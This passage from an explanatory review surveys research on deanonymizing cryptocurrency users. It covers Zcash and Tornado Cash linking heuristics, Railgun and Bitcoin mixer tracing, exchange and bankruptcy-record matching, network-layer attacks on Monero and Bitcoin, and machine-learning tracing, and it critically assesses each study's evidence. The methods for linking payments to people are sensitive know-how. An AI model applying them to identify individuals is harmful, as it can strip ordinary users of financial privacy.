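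The founders usually deposited exactly 249.9999 coins at a time. No withdrawal had that value, but 1,953 withdrawals carried exactly 250.0001 coins and came in the same bursts as the deposits. The researchers attributed all of them to the founders. Mining pools often paid more than a hundred addresses in one withdrawal, and some included an address already known to be their own. Together with Quesnelle's round trips, these habits accounted for most of the money that left the pool:

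| Likely source of the withdrawal | Share of the value withdrawn |
|---|---|
| Miners | 52.1% |
| Founders | 13.5% |
| Others, linked by round trips | 3.5% |
| Total | 69.1% |

The researchers could not verify their rules for identifying founders' and miners' transactions without asking the founders and miners. But 87% of the coins in round trips belonged to transactions the researchers had already attributed to founders or miners, so two different methods identified the same groups. The founders also changed how they moved their coins after learning of the results, which suggests that the rule had correctly identified their transactions.

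The 69.1% is a share of coins, and most of those coins provide no direct information about ordinary users, but those users did lose some anonymity. If a withdrawal could at first have come from any of 100 equally likely coins, an observer could now set aside 69 of them, leaving 31 candidates. That is a loss of log₂(100/31), or about 1.7 bits.

Neither study traced payments made entirely inside the shielded pool. Kappos and colleagues counted 6,934 such transactions, 0.3% of all Zcash transactions. Each showed only its time, fee and a rough indication of how many coins went into it. Because the transactions came in bursts, the researchers concluded that a small number of users probably made many of them, but they could say little more. Payments inside the pool also make round trips harder to find, since they can change an amount before it comes out. Quesnelle looked for round trips in which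 one or two internal payments had reduced the amount by a common fee, and found only 873, worth less than 0.4% of the coins that had entered.

Outside knowledge can make a deposit informative even if nobody can follow it through the pool. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers, a group that leaked hacking tools supposedly created by the US National Security Agency, sold monthly releases for 100 to 500 Zcash coins. Kappos and colleagues searched for infrequent users who had deposited matching sums into the pool and found 24 candidate clusters of addresses. They considered four of these very likely false because the deposits came before the group announced the relevant price. One new user deposited 100 coins in June, 200 in July and 500 in August, matching the group's prices, and had received most of the money from the exchange Bitfinex. An investigator could ask Bitfinex for the user's name. The ledger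 does not show whether the coins went to the Shadow Brokers, and the researchers did not claim that it did.

### Zcash since 2018

These percentages no longer describe Zcash, but the method behind them still applies.

The shielded pool held 3.6% of all coins in January 2018. At the end of 2025 the share was 30.8%, according to Blockworks, a cryptocurrency research company. Blockworks (2026) put it at 31.0% after the first quarter of 2026. The company's *Q2 2026 Quarterly Report* (2026) put it at 26.3% after the second quarter, during which the flaw in the Orchard pool became public. Part of the drop may come from differences in counting, since trackers listed by DefiLlama (2026) disagreed by about 700,000 coins in the middle of the year.

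Founders and miners stood out in 2018 because they accounted for so much of the traffic in a small pool. Their share should be smaller now that other people hold millions of shielded coins. The technology has also changed since the 2017 and 2018 studies, which examined Sprout, Zcash's first shielded pool. Sprout has not supported sending funds since November 2020, according to Blockworks' *Zcash*. No comparable study of its successors appears to have been published.

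Much of the activity still involves moving coins into or out of the shielded pool, which makes the amounts public. Coin Metrics' *Zcash's Breakout and the Revival of On-Chain Privacy*, from November 2025, attributed most of the recent growth to these transfers. Payments within the pool remained a small share. Blockworks counted 559,640 Zcash transactions in the first quarter of 2026, of which 118,484, or 21%, were shielded in some way, compared with about 15% in the data up to January 2018. It is unknown how many transfers into and out of the pool an observer could match today.

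The switch to the Ironwood pool in July 2026 may have made matching easier for a while. Coins moved from Orchard have to leave one pool before they enter the other, and the ledger shows the amount. Ironwood also opened empty, and a payment from it can be hidden only among coins created there. Before Ironwood existed, Blockworks counted an anonymity set of 124.1 million notes (Zcash's term for shielded coins).

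### Habits that undo Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash has separate pools for deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, so an amount shows only which pool was used, but users have made their payments traceable in other ways.

Béres, Seres and colleagues (2020), in *Blockchain is Watching You*, studied the service's early users. Alongside experiments with machine learning, they applied three hand-made rules, which link a deposit and a withdrawal if:

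- the same address made both,
- both offered the same unusual transaction fee, which wallet software would not normally choose and which appeared nowhere else, or
- the depositing and withdrawing addresses also sent money to each other directly.

The researchers suspect that users make the third mistake because they think of the new address as clean. When it runs short of funds, they top it up from an old address, which publicly links the two.

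By April 2020, the three rules together linked 395 of 2,975 withdrawals, or 13%. Cristodaro and colleagues later repeated the address-reuse rule on data up to August 2024, which shows how that habit developed:

| Pool | Linked by any of the three rules, to April 2020 | Address reuse alone, to April 2020 | Address reuse alone, to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 218 of 1,272 (17.1%) | 7.5% | 10% |
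| 1 ether | 110 of 833 (13.2%) | 2.5% | 8% |
| 10 ether | 60 of 738 (8.1%) | 1.1% | 4% |
| 100 ether | 7 of 132 (5.3%) | 1.5% | 13% |

Address reuse rose in every pool. It rose most in the largest pool, where one might expect people to take the most care, but the early figure for that pool is based on only two withdrawals. Some users who reused an address may have changed their minds and taken their money back.

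Reusing an address is strong evidence of a link between a deposit and a withdrawal, but it isn't conclusive. It shows that whoever controls the address made a deposit and later received a withdrawal. If the address made several deposits, reuse doesn't show which one funded the withdrawal. Someone else may also have used their own withdrawal to pay the address's owner.

Cristodaro and colleagues also looked for direct transfers between depositors and recipients, and covered two more blockchains that run Tornado Cash, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. According to the abstract, address reuse and transfers together link 5.1% to 12.6% of withdrawals. The counts in the paper come out slightly differently:

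| Blockchain | Address reuse | Direct transfers | First in, first out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 8.2% | 4.5% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 2.8% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 21.1% |
| Polygon | 4.9% | 9.1% | 20.7% | 34.7% |

Some of the transfers are probably coincidences. To estimate how many links chance would produce, the researchers repeatedly drew random sets of addresses and counted the transfers among them. Half of the sets on Ethereum had more than 1,511 transfers, and one had 56,087. The researchers concluded that they had found more links than chance would explain. This supports the rule in general but doesn't confirm every link it makes.

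The linked withdrawals were worth more than $2.3 billion, nearly all of it on Ethereum. Address reuse, the strongest of the three rules, accounts for over $1.1 billion on Ethereum, almost half of the total, and much of the rest depends on the weakest rule.

### Do people leave in the order they arrived?

The first-in-first-out rule produced most of the links on all three blockchains. After setting aside the addresses found by the other two rules, Cristodaro and colleagues paired each remaining deposit with the earliest withdrawal in the blocks that followed. The rule assumes that people withdraw quickly and in the order they deposited.

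A high number of matches is not evidence for this assumption, because such a rule finds matches whether or not the assumption is true. Suppose 50 people deposit 1 ether each, and then all withdraw in random order. Pairing deposits with withdrawals in order gives 50 links. Each has a 1 in 50 chance of being correct, so on average one link is correct. With 5,000 people, the average would still be one. Coverage is 100% in both cases, but precision falls from 2% to 0.02%.

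The paper is inconsistent about how reliable the rule is. The text calls the rule "speculative" and assigns lower confidence to its results than to the paper's other results. According to the abstract, statistical tests confirm that the matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the only test the paper describes is the comparison with random sets of addresses, which counts transfers and does not examine the order of withdrawals.

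Researchers could check the rule directly against the address-reuse cases, where the right address is known. They could hide the addresses, use the rule to match each withdrawal to a deposit, and count how often the deposit came from the right address. The study instead removed these cases before applying the rule. The check could itself be biased, because people who reuse addresses may also be more impatient than others.

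The known waiting times give some reason for doubt. Most of the users whom Béres and colleagues linked in the 0.1-ether pool had waited less than a day before withdrawing. Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues (2026), in *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility*, measured the delays more precisely for Railgun, which has overtaken Tornado Cash on Ethereum. In 2,904 cases of address reuse, half of the users withdrew within 0.84 days, but one in ten waited more than 115 days.

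Tornado Cash's 1-ether pool on Ethereum received 60,877 deposits in about five years, an average of 33 a day. If its users typically waited 0.84 days before withdrawing, as Railgun's did, about 28 more deposits would arrive during a typical wait. The rule would work only if all those later depositors also withdrew later, which is unlikely when some people wait minutes and others months. It may work better in pools or weeks with fewer deposits.

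The rule probably works less well on careful users. Railgun held 58,633 ether on average while about 320 flowed out each day, so Huseynov and colleagues estimate that money typically stays for around 183 days. This estimate gives more weight to large sums than the median does, but the gap between 183 days and the median of 0.84 suggests that people who reuse addresses don't represent other users well.

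Until someone runs such a check, readers can rely only on the links from address reuse and transfers. First-in-first-out matching adds another 15 to 22 percentage points, but these links are guesses with unknown precision.

### Railgun and the return of the amount

Unlike Tornado Cash, Railgun accepts any amount and lets users pay one another inside its pool. These internal payments should in theory hide more, but Huseynov and colleagues found that only 15% of all the ether ever deposited was still in the pool in April 2026. They concluded that most people still use Railgun as a simple mixer. Because users choose their own amounts, matching amounts can also help link deposits to withdrawals, a clue that Tornado Cash removed by fixing deposit sizes.

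Their rules linked 17.65% of withdrawals on Ethereum to a unique deposit. Address reuse covered 6.1% and direct transfers about 9%. Other links came from people who paid a withdrawal's network fee from an address they had also used to deposit. In 710 cases, users had to reuse an address because money that fails Railgun's blacklist check can return only to the address it came from.

The researchers also looked for groups of deposits that add up to a withdrawal, much as the withdrawals to Q and A added up to A's deposit in the first example. Few withdrawals had exactly one fitting combination, only 85 in the setting they highlight. But some deposits appeared in more of the fitting combinations than others, and the researchers assumed that these were more likely to be the source. On that assumption, the median withdrawal lost 3.42 bits of anonymity, which is like narrowing 10,000 possible deposits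 to about 930. No known cases were available to check the assumption.

The researchers judged the digits in payment amounts too unreliable for tracing. They had expected that people might carry a distinctive string of digits from deposit to withdrawal, but the similarities they found came mostly from round numbers, which many people use.

*The Anonymity Gap* (2026) is stricter and excludes only sources that a system's own rules make impossible, as elimination does for Monero. Across Railgun's four blockchains and five pools of Hinkal, a similar system, this cut the average number of possible source addresses by 40% to 59%, compared with counting everyone who had deposited earlier. Halving the number of possible addresses removes only one bit of anonymity, and most transactions still had many possible sources. Elimination left a single possible address for 1,228 transactions, fewer than 1%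 of those examined. These links are deduced from the rules and don't depend on assumptions about how people behave.

### Why one person's carelessness affects everyone

People who use a pool hide among its other users, so when one person's mistake links their deposit to their withdrawal, the others lose some privacy too. Suppose 100 people have each put 1 ether into Tornado Cash, and 20 of them withdraw to the address they deposited from. The next person to withdraw can hide among at most 80 deposits, however careful they are.

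If 20 of the 100 users in a pool are careless, a careful user loses log₂(100/80), or 0.3 bits, of anonymity. If 95 are careless, the loss is log₂(100/5), or 4.3 bits, and the careful user is hidden in a group of five, although the pool's advertised size is still 100.

Careful users also cannot know in advance how many other people they will be hidden among. Another user who withdrew to a fresh address may send money from it to their old address a year later. That transfer links that user's deposit to their withdrawal, which leaves fewer people to hide among, even for those who withdrew long before. Early Monero users had the same problem when other people later spent coins without decoys.

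Wrong links do a different kind of damage, because one can lead to another. In the example at the start of this section, an observer who has wrongly matched Q with E will treat E's 6 coins as gone. When E's owner withdraws 6 coins, the observer will look for somebody else. The obvious candidate is A's owner, who put in 10 coins and seems to have taken out only 4. If the observer chooses A's owner, each owner will be linked to the other's history.

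### Bitcoin mixers

Custodial Bitcoin mixers pay customers with coins from other sources, so following the deposited coins doesn't lead to the customer's payout. Tippe and Deckers (2025), in *Unmixing the mix*, sent their own money through two such services. At the first, the deposit had still not moved two months later, long after the payout had arrived from other sources.

They then calculated how far an investigator with partial knowledge would get. For the first mixer, they counted the Bitcoin payments in the 24 hours after the deposit that could have been the payout:

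| What the investigator knows | Candidate payments |
|---|---|
| Amount deposited and exact fee, with a single payout | 2 |
| Amount deposited, but only the range of possible fees | 4,453 |
| Amount deposited, with the payout split in two | 461,140 |

The real payout was one of the two candidates in the first row. The last row counts every payment small enough to be part of a split payout, and an investigator could reduce that number by searching for pairs with the right sum. Still, a modest gap in knowledge increased the number of candidates from two to thousands. Each service received only one test payment, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure how often such payments can be traced.

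The researchers also compared two commercial services that score how risky a Bitcoin address is. The two agreed closely about the first mixer. For the second mixer, one service had blacklisted the address that received the researchers' deposit, while the other gave it a risk score of 26%. Neither publishes its methods in enough detail to show which was right.

Researchers can also recognize a mixer by its software. Zavřel, Koutenský and colleagues (2025), in *Tumbling down the stairs*, used one mixer, Anonymixer, 22 times and studied the transactions it produced. Its operator had tried to make them look like the work of many unrelated people by varying their technical settings. But the software chose some combinations that hardly anyone else on the network used, which made the mixer's transactions identifiable.

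Starting from their own payments, the researchers attributed 344 addresses to the mixer and 461 to its customers. They traced payments totaling about 0.85 bitcoin between January 2023 and May 2024, which they believe is far below the mixer's real volume. They had no independent set of known cases, so the precision of these labels is unknown. A matching fingerprint makes it more likely that the mixer created a transaction, but ordinary users' transactions sometimes have the same settings.

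The experiment also showed that tracing coins correctly can still lead to the wrong person. Anonymixer sometimes paid one customer directly with coins that another had just deposited. In two of the tests, the researchers, a group of academics in Brno, received coins that outside information linked to a darknet market. Anyone following those coins from the market would have reached the researchers.

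Public court records contain few signs that matching deposits with payouts has solved major cases. Tippe and Deckers reviewed three US prosecutions in which investigators had to identify the operators of the mixers ChipMixer, Helix and Bitcoin Fog. Investigators made test payments through all three services, but none led directly to an operator. In the ChipMixer case, the FBI found the internet address of one of the service's hidden servers and obtained account details from there. Investigators found Bitcoin Fog's administrator by tracing bitcoins, but those coins had paid for the website's hosting.

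## What leaks outside the ledger?

In the ChipMixer case, a server's internet address helped investigators more than their test payments did. Ordinary payments leave similar traces. Exchanges record who bought coins, wallets broadcast each payment over the internet, and people talk about their money. These traces can matter more than the cryptography because some lead to a name, which a ledger does not contain.

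In this section, deanonymization mostly means linking a payment to a real person, or to a customer record or internet address that could identify one. In the exchange study below, it means linking a payment's source to its destination.

### Coins that change currency

Until October 2018, the trading service ShapeShift let people swap one cryptocurrency for another without opening an account. To exchange bitcoins for Zcash, a customer sent the bitcoins to an address ShapeShift supplied and received Zcash at their own address. The two payments were on different blockchains, so anyone following the bitcoins would lose the trail at ShapeShift.

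ShapeShift's public interface listed its 50 most recent trades, with their currencies, amounts and times. Anyone with a deposit address could also look up where the proceeds had gone. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (Yousaf, Kappos and Meiklejohn, 2019) collected about 2.8 million trades from November 2017 to December 2018. It searched the ledgers of the eight most traded currencies for deposits that matched a trade's amount and time, then checked each candidate against the interface.

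The researchers found both sides of 81.91% of ShapeShift trades, averaged over the eight currencies. Trades out of Zcash were the easiest to follow, at 90.54%, and trades out of Bitcoin were the hardest, at 76.86%, because a busy ledger contains more payments that look alike. ShapeShift's own data confirmed these links, so they are much more reliable than most published links for mixers.

Some customers seem to have used Zcash as a mixer. In 772 cases, somebody swapped into Zcash and a nearly identical sum went back out within half an hour. In 419 of these, the coins left from the same transparent address where they had arrived, so the customer gained no privacy.

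Other customers did use the shielded pool. ShapeShift paid the proceeds of 758 trades directly into it, and in another 1,309 cases the customer moved the coins there in the next transaction. There were also 3,808 trades that began with coins straight from the pool. Yousaf and colleagues could extend the trail on either side of the pool, but they did not link payments through it. For example, where Zcash's ledger shows coins entering the pool, ShapeShift's data might show which Bitcoin address had paid for them.

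The interface also showed which Monero addresses received the proceeds of a trade, which Monero's ledger hides by using one-time addresses. Starscape Capital, an investment firm that promised a 50% return, raised over 2,000 ether in January 2018 and soon disappeared. An address known to belong to it exchanged about 466 ether for Monero in 103 trades, and all the proceeds went to three Monero addresses.

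Trades into Monero on ShapeShift fell from an average of 316 a day to 62 between the month before it began requiring verified accounts and the month after. Verification lets an exchange attach a name to each trade, and a court or government agency may be able to obtain that record.

### Bankruptcy records and public posts

In October 2022, documents from the bankruptcy case of the cryptocurrency platform Celsius Network became public. They listed customers' names next to the date, asset and exact amount of each transaction. The documents left out blockchain addresses, but Ethereum's ledger shows the same dates, assets and amounts, so a reader could search it for the matching transaction.

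Smirnov, Schmid and Victor (2026), in *Pseudonymity at Risk*, estimated how often this would work. For ethical reasons they did not use the real records. They took public deposits to 11 known Celsius wallets on Ethereum, pretended that a leak had revealed certain details, and counted the depositing addresses that fit:

| What the record reveals | Addresses that fit, on average | Depositors singled out |
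|---|---|---|
| Day | 723 | 0.01% |
| Asset | 1,349 | 0.09% |
| Day and asset | 52 | 0.60% |
| Exact amount | 1.39 | 74.98% |
| Day, asset and exact amount | 1.13 | 85.68% |

Most of the identifying information comes from the exact amount. Many people might deposit 1,000 units of a currency, but probably only one would deposit 1,502.37. A record rounded to the nearest hundred would be far less revealing.

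The simulation measures how distinctive the deposits were, but it does not show how many customers anyone has identified. It assumes that each person uses one address, and if a customer deposited directly from another exchange, the match would lead only to that exchange's wallet. A correct match, however, links a name to all the address's other activity on Ethereum, before and after the deposit.

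Less exact details can also identify an address when combined. Among Ethereum addresses with no more than 250 transactions in 2024, an observer who knew five days on which the owner sent a payment could narrow the candidates to 84 on average. Knowing ten days narrowed them to about two, and to the single correct address in 59% of cases. Someone who often mentions their trades online could reveal that many dates without posting an address or an amount.

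Smirnov and colleagues used a language model to search 10,000 Twitter posts about cryptocurrency from 2020 and 2021 for such hints. The model found at least one usable detail in 24% of the posts, though nearly half of the details only named the currency the writer held or moved. The true share could be much lower. When the researchers labeled 300 posts by hand, they appear to have found such details in only 23 (8%), although they missed some that the model caught. They also didn't remove spam or automated accounts, whose claims may be false.

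This kind of matching needs a ledger with readable amounts or activity. Smirnov and colleagues say it is impossible on Monero, which is reasonable because an observer cannot search Monero's ledger for an amount. Their similar claim about mixers such as Tornado Cash is too strong, because many people have linked their own deposits and withdrawals by reusing an address.

### Who announced the payment first?

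A wallet sends each new payment to a node, a computer in the cryptocurrency's network. The node passes it to its neighbors, which pass it to theirs, until every node has a copy. The message doesn't contain the sender's internet address, but each node can record which neighbor it came from.

Suppose Alice's node has ten neighbors and announces her payment to all of them at about the same time. An observer who runs one of the ten will probably hear of the payment from Alice before any copy arrives by a longer route. The observer would therefore naturally guess that the first node to pass on a payment created it. An observer with connections throughout the network can make this guess for many users at once. According to *Dandelion++* (Fanti, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018), researchers used such methods in Bitcoin's early years to link payments to internet addresses with over 30%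 accuracy.

An internet address does not by itself identify a person. The internet provider usually knows which subscriber was using the address, but a household, an office or the customers of a privacy service may share it. The node at that address may also belong to a company that announces payments for thousands of wallets.

Dandelion++, which Fanti and colleagues proposed, makes the first announcement less informative. Alice's node passes her payment to a single neighbor, which passes it to one of its own, and so on for a random number of steps. The last node then broadcasts it to everyone. An observer who traces the broadcast back will reach that last node, which may belong to a stranger. An observer who receives the payment from Alice's node before the broadcast still can't be sure that she created it, because her node also passes on other people's payments.

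Monero relays transactions using Dandelion++, a method meant to stop observers from identifying users in bulk. It is not meant to protect one person against a determined attacker, and it offers no guarantee against an internet provider that controls all of a node's connections.

The protection is modest against an observer who runs enough of the network's nodes. Sharma, Gosain and Diaz simulated this in *On the Anonymity of Peer-To-Peer Network Anonymity Schemes Used by Cryptocurrencies* (2022). An observer who ran 20% of the nodes intercepted more than 70% of payments. For those payments, the original version of Dandelion typically left less than three bits of uncertainty about the sender, equivalent to fewer than eight equally likely senders. A larger network did not help. By comparison, 16 equally likely coins in a Monero ring would give four bits.

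Someone may already be watching Monero's network on a smaller scale. For *Friend or Foe?*, Kopyciok, Schmid and Victor (2025) recorded two days of traffic at five places around the world in June 2025. Of the 13,050 nodes that connected to theirs, 1,877 (14.38%) behaved in ways that Monero's standard software would not. The researchers attribute at least 1,582 nodes to a single operator, mainly because the nodes were in a few tightly packed blocks of internet addresses and advertised one another.

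That operator held 6.69% of the outgoing connections from the researchers' nodes. Dandelion++ sends a payment's first step over an outgoing connection, so the operator would be the first to receive roughly one payment in 15. It is unknown whether the operator uses this position to trace anyone. Kopyciok and colleagues stress that unusual behavior does not prove malicious intent, and some of it could come from research projects or shared servers.

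Monero's developers recommend blocking a list of suspicious addresses. With the list in use and more outgoing connections, the share of connections going to unusual nodes fell from 7.78% to 3.18%. The list omitted 734 of the 1,877 unusual nodes but included all 1,582 nodes of the suspected operator. These counts conflict if all the operator's nodes are among the 1,877, because the list could then omit at most 295. The 1,582 may include addresses that other nodes advertised but that never connected.

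Tor, a network run by volunteers, can hide the user's internet address. It usually sends encrypted traffic through three relays, so that no single relay can identify both the source and the destination. The cryptocurrency's other nodes then receive a connection from Tor instead of from the user's address, and the user's internet provider can't read the messages.

### Recipients exposed by their wallets

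The methods above look for the sender. *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions* (Tramèr, Boneh and Paterson, 2020) describes a way to identify the recipient's node in both Zcash and Monero. Wallets did more work when a payment belonged to their owner, and this slightly changed how the connected node behaved. A remote observer could measure the difference.

Such a leak is called a side channel, because the information escapes through how a program runs rather than through the data it publishes. Here it removed much of the privacy that one-time and shielded addresses are meant to provide, since the observer could tell that several payments had gone to the same user, or find the internet address behind a payment address.

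The observer had to take part in the network while the payment was spreading, so the method doesn't work on older payments. According to Stanford University's summary of the work, both projects fixed the flaws after the researchers reported them, and users with updated software were no longer exposed.

The paper also describes a leak in how Zcash's zero-knowledge proofs were generated. The time a computer took to produce a proof depended on the amount being paid, even though the finished proof revealed nothing about it. An observer would have needed to time the computation, which the researchers thought would be hard to do remotely.

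### Learning to recognize a node's own payments

Bitcoin does not use Dandelion++, but it delays each announcement by a random interval, which makes the simple first-node guess less reliable. *Deanonymizing Bitcoin Transactions via Network Traffic Analysis with Semi-supervised Learning* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether machine learning could still tell the payments a node creates from those it only passes on.

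Semi-supervised learning needs few known answers, and this program starts with none. It first picks out payments whose traffic looks unusual and provisionally labels them as the node's own, then trains a second model on those labels. Only about 90 of the roughly 15,000 payments in the main test came from the node, so a random pick would be right 0.6% of the time.

The method had a precision of 79% and a recall of about 70% when all the node's connections were observed. When only a quarter were observed, precision fell to 50% and recall to 57%. Adding clusters from the multi-input rule raised precision and recall to nearly 60% and 73%. The combination works because inferences from the network data and from the ledger are wrong in different ways, so one can correct the other.

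These figures come from a single node that the researchers ran themselves, and they may not hold elsewhere. When the researchers trained a supervised model on one node and tested it on two others on the live network, it found only about 15% of those nodes' payments. They present this as a reason to prefer the semi-supervised method, which can adapt to each node, but they did not report testing that method on the other nodes.

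Encrypting the traffic between nodes, which Bitcoin's main software now does by default, would not prevent the attack, because the observer is one of the neighboring nodes that the messages are sent to. Zhang and colleagues propose hiding the node's address with Tor or a commercial privacy service, or changing how Bitcoin spreads payments. One such change would be to adopt Dandelion++, which Monero already uses, so the results do not carry over to Monero.

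### Monero over Tor

*Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) reports that Tor can also introduce a weakness. Monero nodes that use Tor's hidden services, which let two computers communicate without learning each other's location, send their own payments by a different route from the payments they pass on for others. A neighbor on that route can therefore tell who created a payment, which Dandelion++ would normally obscure. The paper also shows that an attacker with a suitable position in Tor could connect the node to its real internet address.

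The attack is hard to carry out. The target must use this kind of Tor connection, the attacker must be one of the neighbors to which the target sends its payments, and the target must enter Tor through a relay that the attacker runs. The last condition is the main obstacle. The researchers estimate that an attacker with 179 relays would meet it for 12% of nodes that offer a hidden service and 6% of those that only connect to one.

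Once these conditions held, the step that recovers the internet address made no false matches and found more than 90% of the test cases. The researchers got these results on their own target nodes, which they had set to enter Tor through their own relay. They tested the stages of the attack separately, and say the result shows that the attack is feasible, not that every Monero payment sent over Tor is exposed.

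Their main proposed fix is to extend Dandelion++ to Monero's Tor connections, so that a node's own payments travel the same way as other people's. They also suggest stricter limits on the messages that nodes accept, which would make it harder to find a node's internet address.

### What a perfect ledger would leave

Imagine a ledger that showed only that some valid payment had taken place, with no amounts, addresses or list of possible coins. FCMP++ would bring Monero closer to this. Public records could no longer lead a reader to a matching transaction, but most of the other leaks would remain:

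| Leak | Who can see it | Would it survive a perfect ledger? |
|---|---|---|
| ShapeShift's published trades | Anyone, in 2018 | Partly: outsiders could not find the deposits, but the list of trades would remain |
| An exchange's customer records | The exchange, and a court or agency that obtains them | Yes |
| Bankruptcy records | The court and the parties; anyone, once public | The names and amounts would, but not the match to an address |
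| Posts about one's own payments | Anyone | The posts would, but not the match to an address |
| The first node to announce a payment | Anyone who runs enough nodes; in some cases an internet provider | Yes |
| Differences in a wallet's behavior | Anyone connected to the node at the time | Yes, until developers fix the software |
| Monero's separate route over Tor | A neighbor on that route; finding the internet address also takes a Tor relay | Yes, until developers change the route |

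Fanti and colleagues also say that attackers can identify users through the network "regardless of blockchain implementation". A node announces each payment before the ledger records it, so hiding the ledger record does not hide the announcement.

Business records can also be matched with each other, without using the ledger. Suppose an exchange knows that Alice withdrew 2.3714 units of Monero at noon, and a merchant knows that an anonymous customer paid 2.37 units at 12:40. If nobody else withdrew a similar amount that day, someone with both records would have good reason to suspect Alice. The ledger hides the amounts from outsiders, but the exchange and the merchant have to know the amounts of the transactions they handle.

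## What has machine learning added to hand-made rules?

Learned models find more links through Tornado Cash than hand-made rules do, but the best rules are still slightly more precise. On Monero, the evidence comes mainly from simulations, estimated spending habits and a handful of payments from 2017.

Many reported scores are hard to interpret because researchers rarely know the true links, and some instead test their models against links identified by hand-made rules. A test may also contain equal numbers of true and false links, which never happens in a real search.

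In this section, deanonymization means linking a payment to its source or destination, usually by showing that two addresses have the same owner. Some of the models below do not deanonymize anyone.

### From transactions to a score

Researchers first describe each address by a list of numbers, called features, such as how often it makes deposits, at what hours and with what fees. They then train a model to recognize links, using pairs of addresses that they know or believe share an owner and pairs that probably don't. The trained model can score new pairs.

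Many models also use the graph of which addresses have transacted with one another. A graph neural network starts with each address's features and repeatedly mixes in those of its neighbors. The result is a list of numbers for each address, called an embedding, which after two rounds reflects the address's surroundings up to two steps away. Training adjusts the calculation so that addresses with the same owner get similar embeddings.

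Suppose a deposit address has the embedding (2, 1), and two withdrawal addresses have (1.5, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5). A common way to compare two embeddings is to multiply them entry by entry, add up the products to get x, and turn x into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The first withdrawal address gives x = 3.5 and a score of 0.97. The second gives x = −1.5 and a score of 0.18, so the model ranks the first higher. The chance that the first link is right is usually lower than 97%, because true pairs are usually far more common in the training examples than in a real search.

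### Three different tasks

Papers on "tracing" or "deanonymizing" with machine learning often blur three tasks:

| Task | Typical question | What a correct answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a link | Which deposit funded this withdrawal? | Where the money came from |
| Recognizing an actor | Does this address belong to a mixer? | What kind of party was involved |
| Flagging behavior | Does this payment resemble those of known criminals? | A resemblance, which may be innocent |

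A model's good score on one task is weak evidence that it will do well on others. In *Multi-class Bitcoin mixing service identification based on graph classification*, Hu, Gui and colleagues (2024) identified which mixing service was used with an average F1 score of 95%. (F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are.) A mixer's software produces many similar transactions for a model to learn from. Following one customer's money through the mixer is a different task, and the customer may have used it only once, which would leave the model little to learn from.

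### Monero in simulation

Because Monero's real links are secret, Borggren, Kim and colleagues generated their own data for *Simulated Blockchains for Machine Learning Traceability and Transaction Values* (2020). They ran private Monero networks in which 10 or 50 simulated users paid one another at random intervals. They took 182 features per transaction from each public blockchain, mostly about the timing and rings of the transaction and its neighbors, and got the true answers from the users' wallets.

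The researchers trained a small neural network and a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees. The two did about equally well. The random forest's results were:

| Simulated users | Real coin found in the ring | User identified | User's group identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22.1% | 42.9% | |
| 10, in 2 groups | 32.4% | 41.6% | 96.5% |
| 50, in 2 groups | 31.9% | 1.8% | 52.9% |
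| 50, in 5 groups | 31.4% | 4.9% | 25.0% |

The paper's example ring lists 11 coins, so a random guess would find the real one about 9% of the time. The random forest did two to four times better. But Borggren and colleagues compared it only with random guessing, so the experiment doesn't show whether machine learning beats a hand-made rule such as picking the newest coin.

The model identified users much better than chance among 10 people, but its success rate fell to between 2% and 5% among 50, where chance would give 2%. The researchers attribute this partly to the simulated users being too alike. The 96.5% result for groups is less surprising because the researchers had the simulated users pay only members of their own group, at set times, so the model recovered a pattern built into the data.

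The attempt to recover hidden amounts failed. Both models that tried it did worse than someone who guesses the average amount every time.

### The most likely history of many rings

Yang, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *De-Anonymizing Monero*, use learning for a different purpose. They weight each coin in a ring by how people tend to spend, which OSPEAD also estimates. They then look for the assignment of coins to rings with the highest total weight, given that nobody can spend a coin twice.

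Two invented rings show how considering them together can change a guess:

- Ring 1 lists coin A (60% likely from its age) and coin B (40%).
- Ring 2 lists coin A (90%) and coin C (10%).

A is the best guess for each ring taken separately, but it can't be the coin spent in both. Three combinations remain: ring 1 spent A and ring 2 spent C, with a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06; ring 1 spent B and ring 2 spent A, with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36; or ring 1 spent B and ring 2 spent C, with 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Ring 1 spent B in the last two, which have 0.40 of the total weight of 0.46, so B is now 87% likely to be the coin spent in ring 1.

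Elimination would find nothing here, because no ring has only one possible coin. This makes the approach relevant to modern Monero, where elimination rarely works. However, the weights depend on estimated spending habits, and if those estimates are wrong, the most likely history may be wrong too.

Standard methods for finding the best combination are too slow for a graph the size of Monero's. Yang and colleagues therefore used deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train a program to find a combination that is nearly as good. They report that it was effective on real and synthetic data. The training makes the search practical but adds no evidence about who spent which coin.

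### Nineteen payments from 2017

Venturi, Jerico-Yoldi and colleagues (2025), in *ART*, flag Monero payments that resemble those linked to past crimes. They started from 19 transactions that an earlier investigation had attributed to the Lazarus Group, the hackers believed to be behind the WannaCry ransomware. That investigation relied on ShapeShift's public trade data. For comparison, they randomly picked 150 other transactions from the same three months of 2017.

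For each transaction, the researchers built a graph of its rings and of later transactions that listed its coins, up to two steps away. They trained a random forest on features such as the number of rings and the time between transactions. Because they had so few criminal examples, they generated artificial ones by blending the real ones.

The model had a precision of 100% and a recall of 75% on the test set, but these figures rest on very little data. If the test set held a fifth of the transactions, it contained about four criminal payments and 30 others, and the model found three of the four. Even with no false alarms among 30 innocent payments, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%, which would mean almost 2,000 false alarms on a day with 20,000 payments.

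The test payments also closely resembled the training payments. All 19 belonged to the same laundering operation, with eight made on 3 August, three on 17 August and eight on 2 November. A random split would put payments from the same day in both sets, and the model might recognize that day's activity without having learned anything general about criminals.

Venturi and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the work a partial first step. Even a reliable version would not show which coin in each ring is the real one.

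### Learning from Ethereum names

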